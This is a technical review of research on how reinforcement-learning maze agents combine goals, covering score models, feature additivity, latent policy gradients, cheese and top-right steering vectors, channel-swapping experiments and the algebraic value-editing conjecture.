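A score model requires more than a consistent ranking. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out its classical basis, a theorem that Duncan Luce published in 1959. When every option has some chance of being chosen, scores exist only if the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Brown and Young always offered two objects, so their tests can't show whether a third would change the odds between the first two.

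Predicting which object wins is also a fairly lenient test. Suppose an agent ranks three objects A, B, C in half of all mazes and B, C, A in the other half. It chooses A over B half the time and B over C every time. A score model would have to give A and B equal scores, so A should also beat C every time, but A beats C only half the time. An agent that switches between goals according to context could easily make such choices.

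Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models for such failures by having them compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, the choices were too inconsistent for a single set of scores with independent noise to explain. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In most cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues stress that the models choose "as if" from several rankings, and that this implies nothing about the mechanism.

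Yet single scores can also do well on the lenient test with language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to language models' choices in 28 combinations of model and subject, and all 28 passed a threshold of 85 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, which served only as a sanity check. Brown and Young's 89.73 per cent shows that their agents' choices are far from erratic, but the agents could still be switching between goals.

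### Adding colour and shape

Brown and Young's next model is more specific. It makes an object's value the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. When the agent faces objects A and B, the probability that it reaches A first is

e^(V_A)/(e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. If colour and shape add, the two-by-two test on values should give zero:

V(red cross) − V(red ring) − V(blue cross) + V(blue ring) = 0.

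The model also predicts the values from an agent's training history, using a method Brown and Young call *latent policy gradients*. The method simulates training by updating ten numbers, **w**, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. A *saliency matrix*, S, converts **w** into values for the four colours and six shapes. An object's value is φ · S**w**, where φ lists a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The diagonal entries of S affect how fast the agent comes to value each feature. The other entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. The whole model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents.

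The simulated training increases the sum of the probability of reaching the goal and a bonus for randomness of size τ. It stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. Without a distractor, **w** can only move in one direction, which depends on the goal's features. Training to convergence therefore projects **w** onto the nearest point where the goal's value is about 1.43. A second stage projects again from where the first ended.

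Multiplying the fitted matrix S by its transpose gives the similarities between features. Red's similarity to itself is 4.516, cross's to itself is 8.882, and red's to cross is −0.414. Suppose an agent starts with all values at zero and trains on a red cross. Red's total similarity to the goal is 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102, and cross's is 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468. The required rise of 1.43 splits in proportion to these totals, so red ends up with a value of 0.47 and cross with 0.97. Repeating the calculation for other schedules gives this table.

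| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The third row shows two effects that Brown and Young also saw in the real agents. First, early goals persist, as the diamond keeps nearly all its value after a second stage that never rewards it. Second, existing values inhibit new ones. The agent already values red when the second stage begins, so the total value of a red cross needs to rise only a little, and the cross itself ends up with a value of 0.36 instead of 0.97. The real agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross likewise valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. A similar effect, called blocking, occurs in animal conditioning, and Robert Rescorla's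 1972 model of it partly inspired Brown and Young.

The last two rows show that order also matters. In the real agents, it had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

Although values in this model add exactly across features, the effects of successive training stages do not add. Starting from zero, training on the red diamond changes the value of the cross by −0.20, and training on the red cross changes it by 0.97. These changes sum to 0.77, but running the two stages in that order changes the value by 0.36, an interaction of −0.41. The second stage closes whatever gap the first one left, so its effect depends on the first stage. If real training works in a similar way, someone who trains a new goal into an agent can't predict the result from that goal alone, even if the agent's goals add when it makes a choice.

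### How well the sum fits

Brown and Young scored each model by its average KL divergence from the observed frequencies of the three outcomes, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Model | All agents | Held-out agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.0921 | – |
| Separate value for each feature, fitted to each agent | 0.1247 | – |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 |
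| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.1534 | 0.1554 |
| Pairwise feature terms, diagonal matrix | 0.1605 | 0.1637 |
| No pairwise terms, diagonal matrix | 0.1765 | 0.1786 |
| Last stage of training only | 0.2041 | 0.2073 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3679 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order barely changes them on average. Order matters more when the model has to extrapolate. When fitted only to single-stage agents, the full model scored 0.1851 on two-stage agents, and the version that ignores order scored 0.2018.

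The model with pairwise terms directly challenges addition, because it allows a red cross to be worth more or less than red plus cross. Its worse fit than latent policy gradients is not clear evidence for addition, because Brown and Young limited its parameters by giving it a diagonal saliency matrix, which rules out feature confusion. The fair comparison is with the additive model that has the same restriction. There, the pairwise terms reduced the error from 0.1765 to 0.1605, and they also helped on held-out agents.

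The benefit is less clear once episodes in which the agent reached neither object are left out. Pairwise terms then raised directional accuracy from 75.3 to 77.3 per cent but also raised the KL divergence from 0.0823 to 0.0856. Brown and Young did not fit a model with both pairwise terms and a full matrix, so they lack the comparison needed to answer the question.

The first two rows of the table give a cleaner test because they don't depend on any theory of training. Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, first with a free value for each object and then with each value constrained to be a sum over the object's features. They present the errors of these two fits as lower bounds for any score model and any additive score model, respectively. Requiring colour and shape to add raises the error from 0.0921 to 0.1247.

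Some of that gap is inevitable, because extra free values always improve a fit. The per-object version has 15 more effective free values per agent. Each agent's data contain 552 independent frequencies, two for each pair of objects, so 15 extra values would remove only about 3 per cent of the additive version's error if that error had no pattern. They remove 26 per cent, so colour and shape do interact in these agents' choices. Addition is still a good approximation, because the additive version achieves 88 per cent of the per-object version's improvement over assigning equal probabilities.

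Even fitting a separate value for every object leaves an error of 0.0921. With 100 episodes per pair, chance variation should account for only about 0.01, so most of the error probably reflects choices that no fixed set of values can describe.

One reason may be that agents sometimes step on objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, placed an invisible object in small mazes and found that an agent stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the visible goal. At that rate, even an agent that cares only about one object will appear to choose it only about 80 per cent of the time. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, a score model predicts that A beats C 94 per cent of the time, but accidents this frequent would keep the observed figure lower. Brown and Young's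 mazes are larger, so the effect there may be weaker.

### Whose features are they?

The fitted interaction also depends on listing the right features. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced this in a simpler maze and then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of these agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

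Their explanation is that yellow in a digital image is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that rely on green are drawn to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. The preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the preference for the gem over the red line, so colour channels explained much but not all of the behaviour.

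A network could therefore only add its own features together and still appear to have interactions when a researcher describes the objects by colour and shape. Brown and Young reduced this risk by using red, green and blue objects that each occupy a single colour channel. Shape usually guided their agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

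Brown and Young used only one random seed per training schedule, so a single agent's preferences may not reflect what its schedule generally produces. Averages over many schedules are more reliable. The comparison between per-object and per-feature values is unaffected because it fits each agent separately. Differences between seeds may explain some of the gap between the per-feature fit (0.1247) and latent policy gradients (0.1513), since a model given only the training schedule can't predict them.

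### The mouse at its decision squares

The maze agent's two goals conflict more directly, because they are in different places and it can only go towards one of them. Mini and colleagues ran network 5 on 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, where it was during training, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

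They then used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements of each maze to predict the log-odds that the mouse gets the cheese. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

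The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The regression makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse will reach the cheese, so the mouse's choices are partly predictable from the maze.

The individual weights are harder to trust. The last two distances have a correlation of 0.886, and a regression can shift weight between correlated measurements, or even reverse a sign, with little loss of accuracy. Mini and colleagues started with six distances that were each predictive alone, refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and kept the three whose signs never changed. Dropping either of the correlated distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while dropping the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9 per cent.

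Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who worked on the study, published a longer account of these statistics on the Alignment Forum. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, they found that dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese from the regression did not reduce its accuracy. They are only weakly confident that this distance influences the mouse, but they are confident that the other two do, partly because they also edited mazes by hand. Lengthening the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed reliably made the mouse less likely to step towards it. The regressions on 13 of the maze networks show a similar pattern. The weights on the other two distances were negative in every network, but the weight on the straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three and positive in one.

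The most predictive distance was the one between the cheese and the corner. Distances from the decision square to the corner did no better alone than always guessing cheese. These results don't fit easily with the simplest additive account, in which each goal pulls harder when the mouse is closer to it. The strength of one goal seems to depend on its position relative to the other. Grietzer and Turner suggest that this is because the moves towards cheese that earned reward in training were nearly always towards cheese near the corner, so the cheese may pull harder in mazes that resemble those. The pulls could still add once the cheese's pull has been adjusted for its location.

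The regression can't distinguish between these accounts because it is additive by construction, and Mini and colleagues report no version with interaction terms to compare it with. Grietzer and Turner had the impression that the distances affect the outcome smoothly, without thresholds, but a sharp switch whose threshold varies from maze to maze would also look smooth when averaged across mazes. They also point out that data from decision squares alone can't distinguish a mouse whose priorities change as it moves from one that follows a single, complicated utility function throughout.

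### A race that looks like a sum

Even if an additive score model fit an agent's choices perfectly, the fit would not show what mechanism produces them. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which students and professors arrive at a poster at random, at average rates of 8 and 2 an hour. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. A score model with scores of log 8 and log 2 gives the same probability, although the order of arrival alone determines the outcome and nothing weighs one option against the other.

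An equivalent procedure adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's score and picks the largest total. A policy could do something similar without any internal randomness. Suppose each object produces a signal equal to its value plus a disturbance that depends on features of the maze, such as where the walls are. A later layer passes on only the larger signal, and the agent heads for that object. If the disturbances vary across mazes like Gumbel noise, the agent's choice frequencies will match the score model exactly. In any single maze, however, the object with the smaller signal has no influence on the action.

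The values within such a race don't have to be sums either. Each object's arrival rate is the exponential of its score, so a network that multiplied a colour signal by a shape signal to set the rate would make the same choices as one that added a colour value to a shape value to get the score.

Suppose the signals in one maze are 3 for A and 1 for B. One edit lowers A's signal by 1.5, and another raises B's by 1. With either edit alone, A still wins and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. With both, B wins by 2 to 1.5 and the agent turns round. If the signals instead combined additively in the logits, so that L was A's signal minus B's, L would fall from 2 to 0.5 with the first edit, to 1 with the second, and to −0.5 with both, with no interaction. Averaged over many mazes, the two designs would produce the same choice frequencies, even after these edits. To tell them apart, a researcher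 has to change the activations and compare the logits within a single maze.

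## Adding and subtracting activation vectors in a maze agent

Mini and colleagues changed the activations of network 5 with two steering vectors, one for the cheese and one for the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector draws it into the corner. In the maze they show, doing both at once has both effects. This is the most direct evidence so far that the two goals add, but they only show pictures of the policy and don't measure the interaction.

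### Making the two vectors

To make the cheese vector for a maze, the researchers start with two images of the maze, one with the cheese and one without. In both, the mouse is on its starting square in the bottom-left corner. They run the network on each image and record the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through. The cheese vector is the activations with the cheese minus the activations without it.

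They then run the mouse through the maze with the cheese in place. At every square, the network computes its activations up to that layer as usual. They add the cheese vector, multiplied by a coefficient, and the remaining layers turn the result into an action. A coefficient of −1 subtracts the vector, and +1 adds it.

The top-right vector came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more inclined to head toward the top-right corner when it can get closer to it. Walls often cut off the extreme corner, so in a March 2023 post, Turner edited a maze to open a path all the way there, leaving the cheese where it was and the mouse on its starting square. The top-right vector is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original, at the same layer as before. In Turner's experience, the corner has to be reachable, so opening one isolated square there is not enough.

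The appendix to the paper by Mini and colleagues gives the same procedure. The formula in their main text reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of one of the two mazes. Taken literally, it would produce a vector pointing the wrong way with the cheese vector mixed into it.

### Is subtraction just deletion?

On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector turns the activations with cheese into the activations without cheese by definition. Turner illustrates this with a toy network whose two activations are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1), so subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2). Once the mouse has moved, the activations might be (0, 0). Subtracting the same vector then gives (−1, −1), which may not match what the network would have computed there without the cheese. Turner concludes that the method's success away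 from the starting square is a real finding.

The network's structure weakens this argument somewhat. Each activation in a convolutional layer depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so information travels only a limited distance in the first half of the network. Mini and colleagues calculated that a pixel in the corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel at this layer, while a pixel in the middle can affect 100, a block of 10 by 10. The cheese vector is therefore zero except in a block around the cheese. The mouse affects a similar block around itself. If the cheese's block overlaps neither the mouse's current block nor the one around its starting square, the mouse's position doesn't affect the activations near the cheese. Subtracting the vector then leaves exactly the activations the network would have had without the cheese.

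Each channel's 16 by 16 grid covers a picture 25 maze squares wide, so ten activations span about 16 squares. The mouse can be that far from the cheese, horizontally or vertically, in the largest mazes but not in small ones, which the game surrounds with extra wall to fill the picture. In small mazes, the signals from the mouse and the cheese can therefore mix before they reach the edited layer, and subtraction may not match deletion.

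Mini and colleagues checked the match directly by comparing the policy after subtracting the cheese vector with the unmodified policy in the same maze without cheese. The two policies behaved the same in two of their example mazes, which the game generates from seeds 0 and 12. They behaved differently in a few other mazes, and the example given is seed 7. That maze is small, which fits the overlapping-blocks explanation, but one maze can't confirm it. Plotting the mismatch against the distance between mouse and cheese would be a simple test.

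The top-right vector should behave similarly. It is zero except around the newly opened path, so when the mouse is far from the corner, adding the vector gives the activations the network would compute if the path were there.

### One vector at a time

Mini and colleagues measured the effect of each vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of the step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of nearly 5 on the logit scale. Most of the lost probability went to the step towards the corner. The probability of the cheese step rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

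To check whether such a large edit worked simply by disrupting the network, the researchers instead added random numbers about as large as the entries in the cheese vector. This made the policy somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to navigate.

Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to step towards the corner. In seed 0, the unmodified mouse settled lower down on the right-hand side, but with the vector it reached the corner. Turner found the same improvement in seeds 2 and 22. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and it had no effect in seed 1.

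Reversing the sign of either vector did not reverse its effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to step towards the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to step towards the corner. Mini and colleagues tried to optimise both vectors' coefficients, but this made no appreciable difference.

Turner also varied the strength of the top-right vector in seed 0.

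| Coefficient | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | In the right-hand column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly unchanged, but more likely to go up in the right-hand column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left everywhere |

Turner concludes that the attraction is highly adjustable, with half the vector increasing it a little and one or two times the vector increasing it a lot. That may hold for small multiples, but the response is far from proportional. The effect grows as the multiple rises from 0.5 to 1, changes little between 1 and 5, and is different in kind by 20.

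Adding a vector with a coefficient of 1 is the same as making two identical edits of 0.5 each, so a sweep of coefficients is a series of two-by-two tests in which the vector is paired with itself. If every such pair had an interaction of zero, the effect on L would be linear in the coefficient. Over a wide enough range, the top-right vector's effect is not linear, even though only one goal is involved. An interaction between two different vectors could likewise come from the size of the edits rather than from a conflict between goals.

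### Other mazes and other networks

The cheese vector depends on where the cheese is and hardly at all on the walls. The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues found that a vector transfers only if the cheese in the new maze is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze.

The cheese vector makes the mouse ignore cheese in one part of the picture, so the researchers have to compute a new vector when the cheese moves. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to weaken the cheese goal wherever the cheese is.

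The top-right vector appears to transfer more widely. When Turner added the vector from seed 0 in seed 2, the mouse went to the corner. In seed 28 the mouse didn't quite reach the corner, and the vector's effect looked more like "go up and then right". But the corner is always in about the same place in mazes of similar size, so these transfers don't show that the vector would work for a corner somewhere else in the picture.

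One of Turner's odder results suggests that a top-right vector marks a location in the picture rather than strengthening a general drive towards the top right. A top-right vector from seed 1, a small maze, attracted the mouse to the middle of a larger maze, seed 60. The game places a small maze in the centre of the picture and fills the rest with wall, so the small maze's top-right corner is near the middle of the large one. A stronger general drive should have sent the mouse to the top right of the larger maze.

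Turner then tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after predicting an 80 per cent chance that it would visibly work in at least seven of them. Subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in all of them except networks 1 and 2. Network 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, and network 2 does so too rarely to give a clear result. In network 14, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, and Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might suit that network better.

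Turner judged success by looking at maps of the policy and reported this check only for the cheese vector. The replications therefore support the claim that subtracting that vector removes the cheese's influence, but they provide no further evidence on combining the two vectors.

### Both vectors at once

Turner's post shows the policy with the cheese vector subtracted, with the top-right vector added, and with both changes. The caption describes the effects as "roughly additive". Mini and colleagues are more cautious in the appendix of their later paper, where they write that the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere" and give one example maze.

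The pictures show an arrow on each square of the maze. Its horizontal component is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left, and its vertical component is the probability of going up minus the probability of going down. With both changes made, the arrows lead to the extreme top-right corner instead of the cheese. So the combination works in that maze, and the mouse still navigates competently.

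Finding out whether the effects add would require running the two-by-two test at the decision squares of many mazes. Neither the post nor the paper reports an estimate of the interaction, I. Collecting the data would take little compute, since each maze needs only four runs of the network.

Arrows are a poor substitute for that estimate. In an invented example, the cheese step at a decision square has the median probability of 0.81 and the only other likely step is towards the corner, so L is 1.45. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers L by 4.93, which brings the probability of the cheese step down to 0.03, and adding the top-right vector alone lowers L by 2. The last column gives two possible results of making both changes.

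| | Cheese vector subtracted | Top-right vector added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L if the effects add | −3.48 | −0.55 | −5.48 |
| Probability of the cheese step | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| L if the second vector does nothing once the first has acted | −3.48 | −0.55 | −3.48 |
| Probability of the cheese step | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The interaction is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, where it is as large as the whole effect of the top-right vector. But the arrows for the two cases would look almost the same, because 0.004 and 0.03 are both close to zero.

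In seed 0, the top-right vector mainly affects the upper-right part of the maze, near where the unmodified mouse stops short, while the cheese vector mainly affects the route to the cheese. A picture of the two combined can therefore show little more than each edit's separate changes in different parts of the maze. Only squares where each vector changes L by itself could reveal an interaction, and the arrows don't mark which squares those are.

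The researchers were surprised that the vectors did not interfere with each other, since nobody had trained the network to behave sensibly with its activations edited this way. It is less surprising given that each activation in the early layers depends on only a small part of the image. If the cheese is far enough from the corner, the two vectors change different activations. If the mouse is also far from both, the later layers compute exactly what they would for a real picture of the same maze with the cheese gone and the path open, so the network will handle the edits if it can handle that picture.

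This suggests the even simpler experiment of showing the unmodified network four pictures, with the cheese present or absent and the path open or closed, and calculating I from the logits. In mazes where the distances are large enough, I would be the same as for the vectors. Any interaction would have to arise in the second half of the network, where layers combine information from distant parts of the maze. The network ends with a linear layer that takes in the whole grid, a rectifier, and another linear layer that produces the logits, so signals from the cheese and the corner could interact in at least one place.

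A commenter on Turner's post, abhatt349, wrote the claim out as an equation. Let diff(*s*, *t*) be the change in a later part of the network when one adds *s* times the cheese vector and *t* times the top-right vector. The effects add if

diff(*s*, *t*) = diff(*s*, 0) + diff(0, *t*).

With L as the output, the two sides differ by I. abhatt349 interprets Turner's evidence as showing that the equation roughly holds when *s* is negative, *t* is positive and neither is too large. What happens elsewhere is unknown. The commenter was particularly surprised by the apparent hard boundaries at *s* = 0 and *t* = 0, where each vector stops working.

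The choice of vectors may also make the result look stronger than it is. In January 2023, Turner tried and failed to find vectors other than the cheese vector. The top-right vector was found later, so the only two vectors tested together had each already worked well alone.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

The boundary at zero itself means that the effects don't add. If we treat subtracting the cheese vector and adding it as two separate edits, making both leaves L unchanged because they cancel. If subtraction alone lowers L by 5 and addition alone does nothing, the separate effects sum to −5 while the combined effect is 0, so I is 5. The same holds for the top-right vector, with the signs reversed.

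Saturation in the final probabilities can't explain this for the cheese. The median starting probability was 0.81, and adding 5 on the logit scale would raise it above 0.99. For the corner, the plots of decision squares are less conclusive. In at least half the mazes, the probability of the step towards the corner started at 0.19 or less, and a fall from there to 0.1 would be easy to overlook. But Turner's maps for seeds 0 and 2 cover every square, including those where the mouse already heads for the top right, and subtracting the vector made practically no difference there either.

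The pattern is clearer if we scale each signal so that 0 means the cheese (or the path to the corner) is absent and 1 means it is present.

| Amount of signal | Cheese | Path to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Not reported | Vector subtracted: almost no change |
| 0 | Vector subtracted: mouse mostly ignores the cheese | Original maze |
| 1 | Original maze | Vector added: mouse goes to the corner |
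| 2 | Vector added: almost no change | Not reported |

Both vectors have their effect between 0 and 1, the range that real mazes produce. The cheese vector works only when subtracted because the cheese signal starts at the top of its range, and the top-right vector works only when added because the path signal starts at the bottom. If this is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty spot, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with an open path should weaken the pull of the corner. Where the distances are large enough, both predictions follow directly from how the vectors are made.

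Something after the edited layer must still flatten the response outside this range, and rectifier saturation is an obvious candidate. Rectifiers already at zero would explain the flat response to the path signal. They could also put a ceiling on the effect of the cheese signal. For example, if a later unit responds to the absence of cheese, a rectifier could hold it at zero while cheese is visible. Strengthening the cheese signal would then change nothing, while removing it would switch the unit on.

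Adding the cheese vector did increase network 6's cheese-seeking in seed 0, although Turner found that networks 5 and 6 otherwise responded very similarly to the vector. The ceiling in network 5 is therefore evidently not an inevitable result of the maze game or the training method.

To explain why the vector transfers between mazes, abhatt349 favoured the idea that it might "choose between circuits", or set how much weight different rules of thumb get. This would be a form of gating. It could also produce the asymmetry, because if the visible cheese has already switched on a cheese-seeking circuit, a stronger signal would have no further effect.

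As the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, a gate should leave L nearly unchanged up to some threshold and then shift it abruptly, while a saturating response should rise and level off more gradually. Crossing the gate's threshold should also change how strongly the other vector acts. Turner found minor effects at 0.5 and strong ones at 1, which fits either account because two points can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope. To help locate the source of the nonlinearity, abhatt349 suggested tracking the output of the next few layers as the coefficient moves away from zero in small steps. If those layers respond linearly, the nonlinearity must arise in later ones.

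### A change of perception or a change of motivation?

Mini and colleagues describe the top-right vector in terms of motivation. They hypothesize that the policy tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises this priority. Alternatively, the vectors might change the network's representation of the maze without changing its goals.

The evidence mostly favours a perceptual explanation of the cheese vector. Subtracting it often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Subtraction works only near the cheese's original position, and adding the vector when the cheese is already visible does nothing. Mini and colleagues give "hides the cheese location" as an important approximation to what subtraction does, though seed 7 shows that this description is incomplete.

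A reader of Turner's post proposed a similar account of the top-right vector. Suppose the mouse values a square by its distance to the right plus its distance up, with a bonus of 10 for the cheese. If the cheese is 10 squares right and 10 up, it is worth 30, and the mouse chooses it over the best other square within reach, which is worth 28. If the vector makes the network respond as though a path led to a corner 24 squares right and 24 up, that corner is worth 48, and the mouse goes there instead, even though its preferences haven't changed.

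In this example, hiding the cheese lowers its advantage over the other destination by 10, from 2 to −8. Opening the path alone lowers it by 20, to −18. Doing both lowers it by 30, to −28, so the effects add even though neither edit changes a goal. Even a measured interaction of zero between the two vectors would therefore not show what they had changed.

The perceptual account also explains why subtracting the top-right vector does nothing, because it removes the signs of a path that wasn't there. But abhatt349 was not fully convinced, since the network presumably uses information about the path to compute how attractive the top right is. If the vector changed that attraction, subtracting the vector should have an effect whether or not a path exists. The commenter suggested making and applying the vector at a later layer, which might be more likely to represent the attraction itself. A weaker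 asymmetry between adding and subtracting at that layer would support the idea that the current layer mainly represents the maze's layout.

In the discussion of the first online account by Mini and colleagues, another reader noted that subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would erase it. The reader predicted that subtraction would keep working at later layers as long as the network was mainly decoding the picture, and would stop working where it began to plan. Turner had chosen the layer by subtracting the cheese vector at each available layer and keeping the one where the result seemed interesting. That choice seems at odds with the prediction, because the cheese affects even fewer activations in earlier layers, so subtraction should come closer to exact deletion there. But whether a result seems interesting is a subjective judgment, and comparing all the layers on the same 100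 mazes would be much more informative.

Part of the disagreement is about what "motivation" means. One commenter asked why the researchers spoke of cheese-seeking motivation when they had changed a channel that might only record where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "motivation" they meant any part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a target that moves with the cheese. On that definition, changing where the network locates the cheese is one way of changing the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look motivational by themselves. In another reply, the cheese-tracking channels are compared to perceptual gates, each leading to a computation that pursues cheese under slightly different conditions.

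The commenter's practical objection still applies under the changed definition. In a maze, changing where the cheese appears to be has a predictable result, but a more capable agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many different ways, so editing its beliefs would not reliably control what it does. Turner agreed, and said the work was interesting mainly as a way to understand how learned motivations are structured.

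### From two vectors to a conjecture

Turner and colleagues proposed the *algebraic value-editing conjecture*, which is much broader than anything they had tested in mazes. The conjecture is that simple additions and subtractions of activations can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. In their proposed example, a researcher would run a language model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add that vector to later runs.

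Turner revised his estimate of the probability that such edits would work in language models as the maze results came in. It started at 60 per cent, fell to 35 per cent on 4 March 2023 and rose to 65 per cent five days later, after further results and the discovery of related work. Two readers of Turner's post gave probabilities of 70 and 80 per cent that edits which worked well could also be combined.

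Whether vectors combine matters to the conjecture because Turner hoped that engineers could mix many of them, adding or subtracting each one strongly or weakly, or leaving it out. The maze results only partly support this. Each of network 5's two vectors works only when added or only when subtracted, so half of the proposed settings would do nothing, and the evidence for combining vectors covers only one pair. The basic conjecture can still be true if effects don't add, since an edit can be useful alone even if its effects are unpredictable when combined with others.

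In *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei set out to try the method outside the cheese mazes. The presentation describes agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm used for the maze networks, in DoorKey and Four-Rooms, two games from the Minigrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent needs a key to get through a locked door. Wei planned to make a "key vector" from observations with and without the key and subtract it so that the agent would avoid the key.

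Wei's presentation is best read as a plan for a replication. It lists replicating the results in the new environment as future work, and its conclusions about coefficients and directions restate Turner's findings with the cheese and top-right vectors. One slide, however, describes the subtraction as working even after the agent has left its starting position.

The new games would have been a harder test. The maze network always receives the whole maze as input, so the cheese stays in the same place in the observation while the mouse moves. Wei's agents have limited vision, and in Minigrid the view moves and turns with the agent, so the key's place in the observation changes at almost every step. If a key vector depends on position as much as the cheese vector does, a key vector computed at the starting square should stop working once the key has moved more than slightly within the agent's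 view.

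## Swapping and editing the channels that track one goal

The cheese vector spans all 128 channels of the edited layer, so its success doesn't show which of them carry the cheese signal. Grietzer looked through the channels it changes and noticed that channel 55 activates positively at the cheese and negatively elsewhere. When he set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse sought the cheese slightly but reliably less, and Mini and colleagues report no other effect on its behaviour. Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose positive activations track the cheese's location.

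More than eleven channels may track the cheese, because some could encode its position in a pattern that is hard to see. The researchers then changed the activations of the eleven channels they had found to test whether later layers use them.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

If the eleven channels affect the mouse's behavior only by encoding the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change its behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved there.

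Mini and colleagues tried both kinds of swap across 200 mazes. Swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the activations came from mazes with the cheese in the same place.

The swap may also have worked in some of the other 60 per cent. A mouse already heading for the corner will keep going if it would ignore cheese at the new location, and it tends to ignore cheese far from the corner. The 11 per cent is harder to explain by the location of the cheese, which is the only thing the two mazes share, so the eleven channels must also affect the mouse, more weakly, through something else.

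The researchers also ran a version of causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends replacing activations in every way that a hypothesis implies should leave the behaviour unchanged, then checking whether it does. The replacements come from other inputs because the hypothesis is usually that a component carries no relevant information. Zeroing the component tests something different, because later layers may depend on its usual range of values even if they don't depend on what it encodes.

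For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured how much the action probabilities changed on average across all free squares. They repeated this with eleven other channels chosen at random, and also compared channel 55 with channel 52, which was chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
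| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location matters for the eleven tracking channels and makes no clear difference for the others. But the figure of 0.88 per cent is higher than the figure for random channels, and it should be close to zero if the tracking channels carried only that location. Turner found these results a bit weaker than expected.

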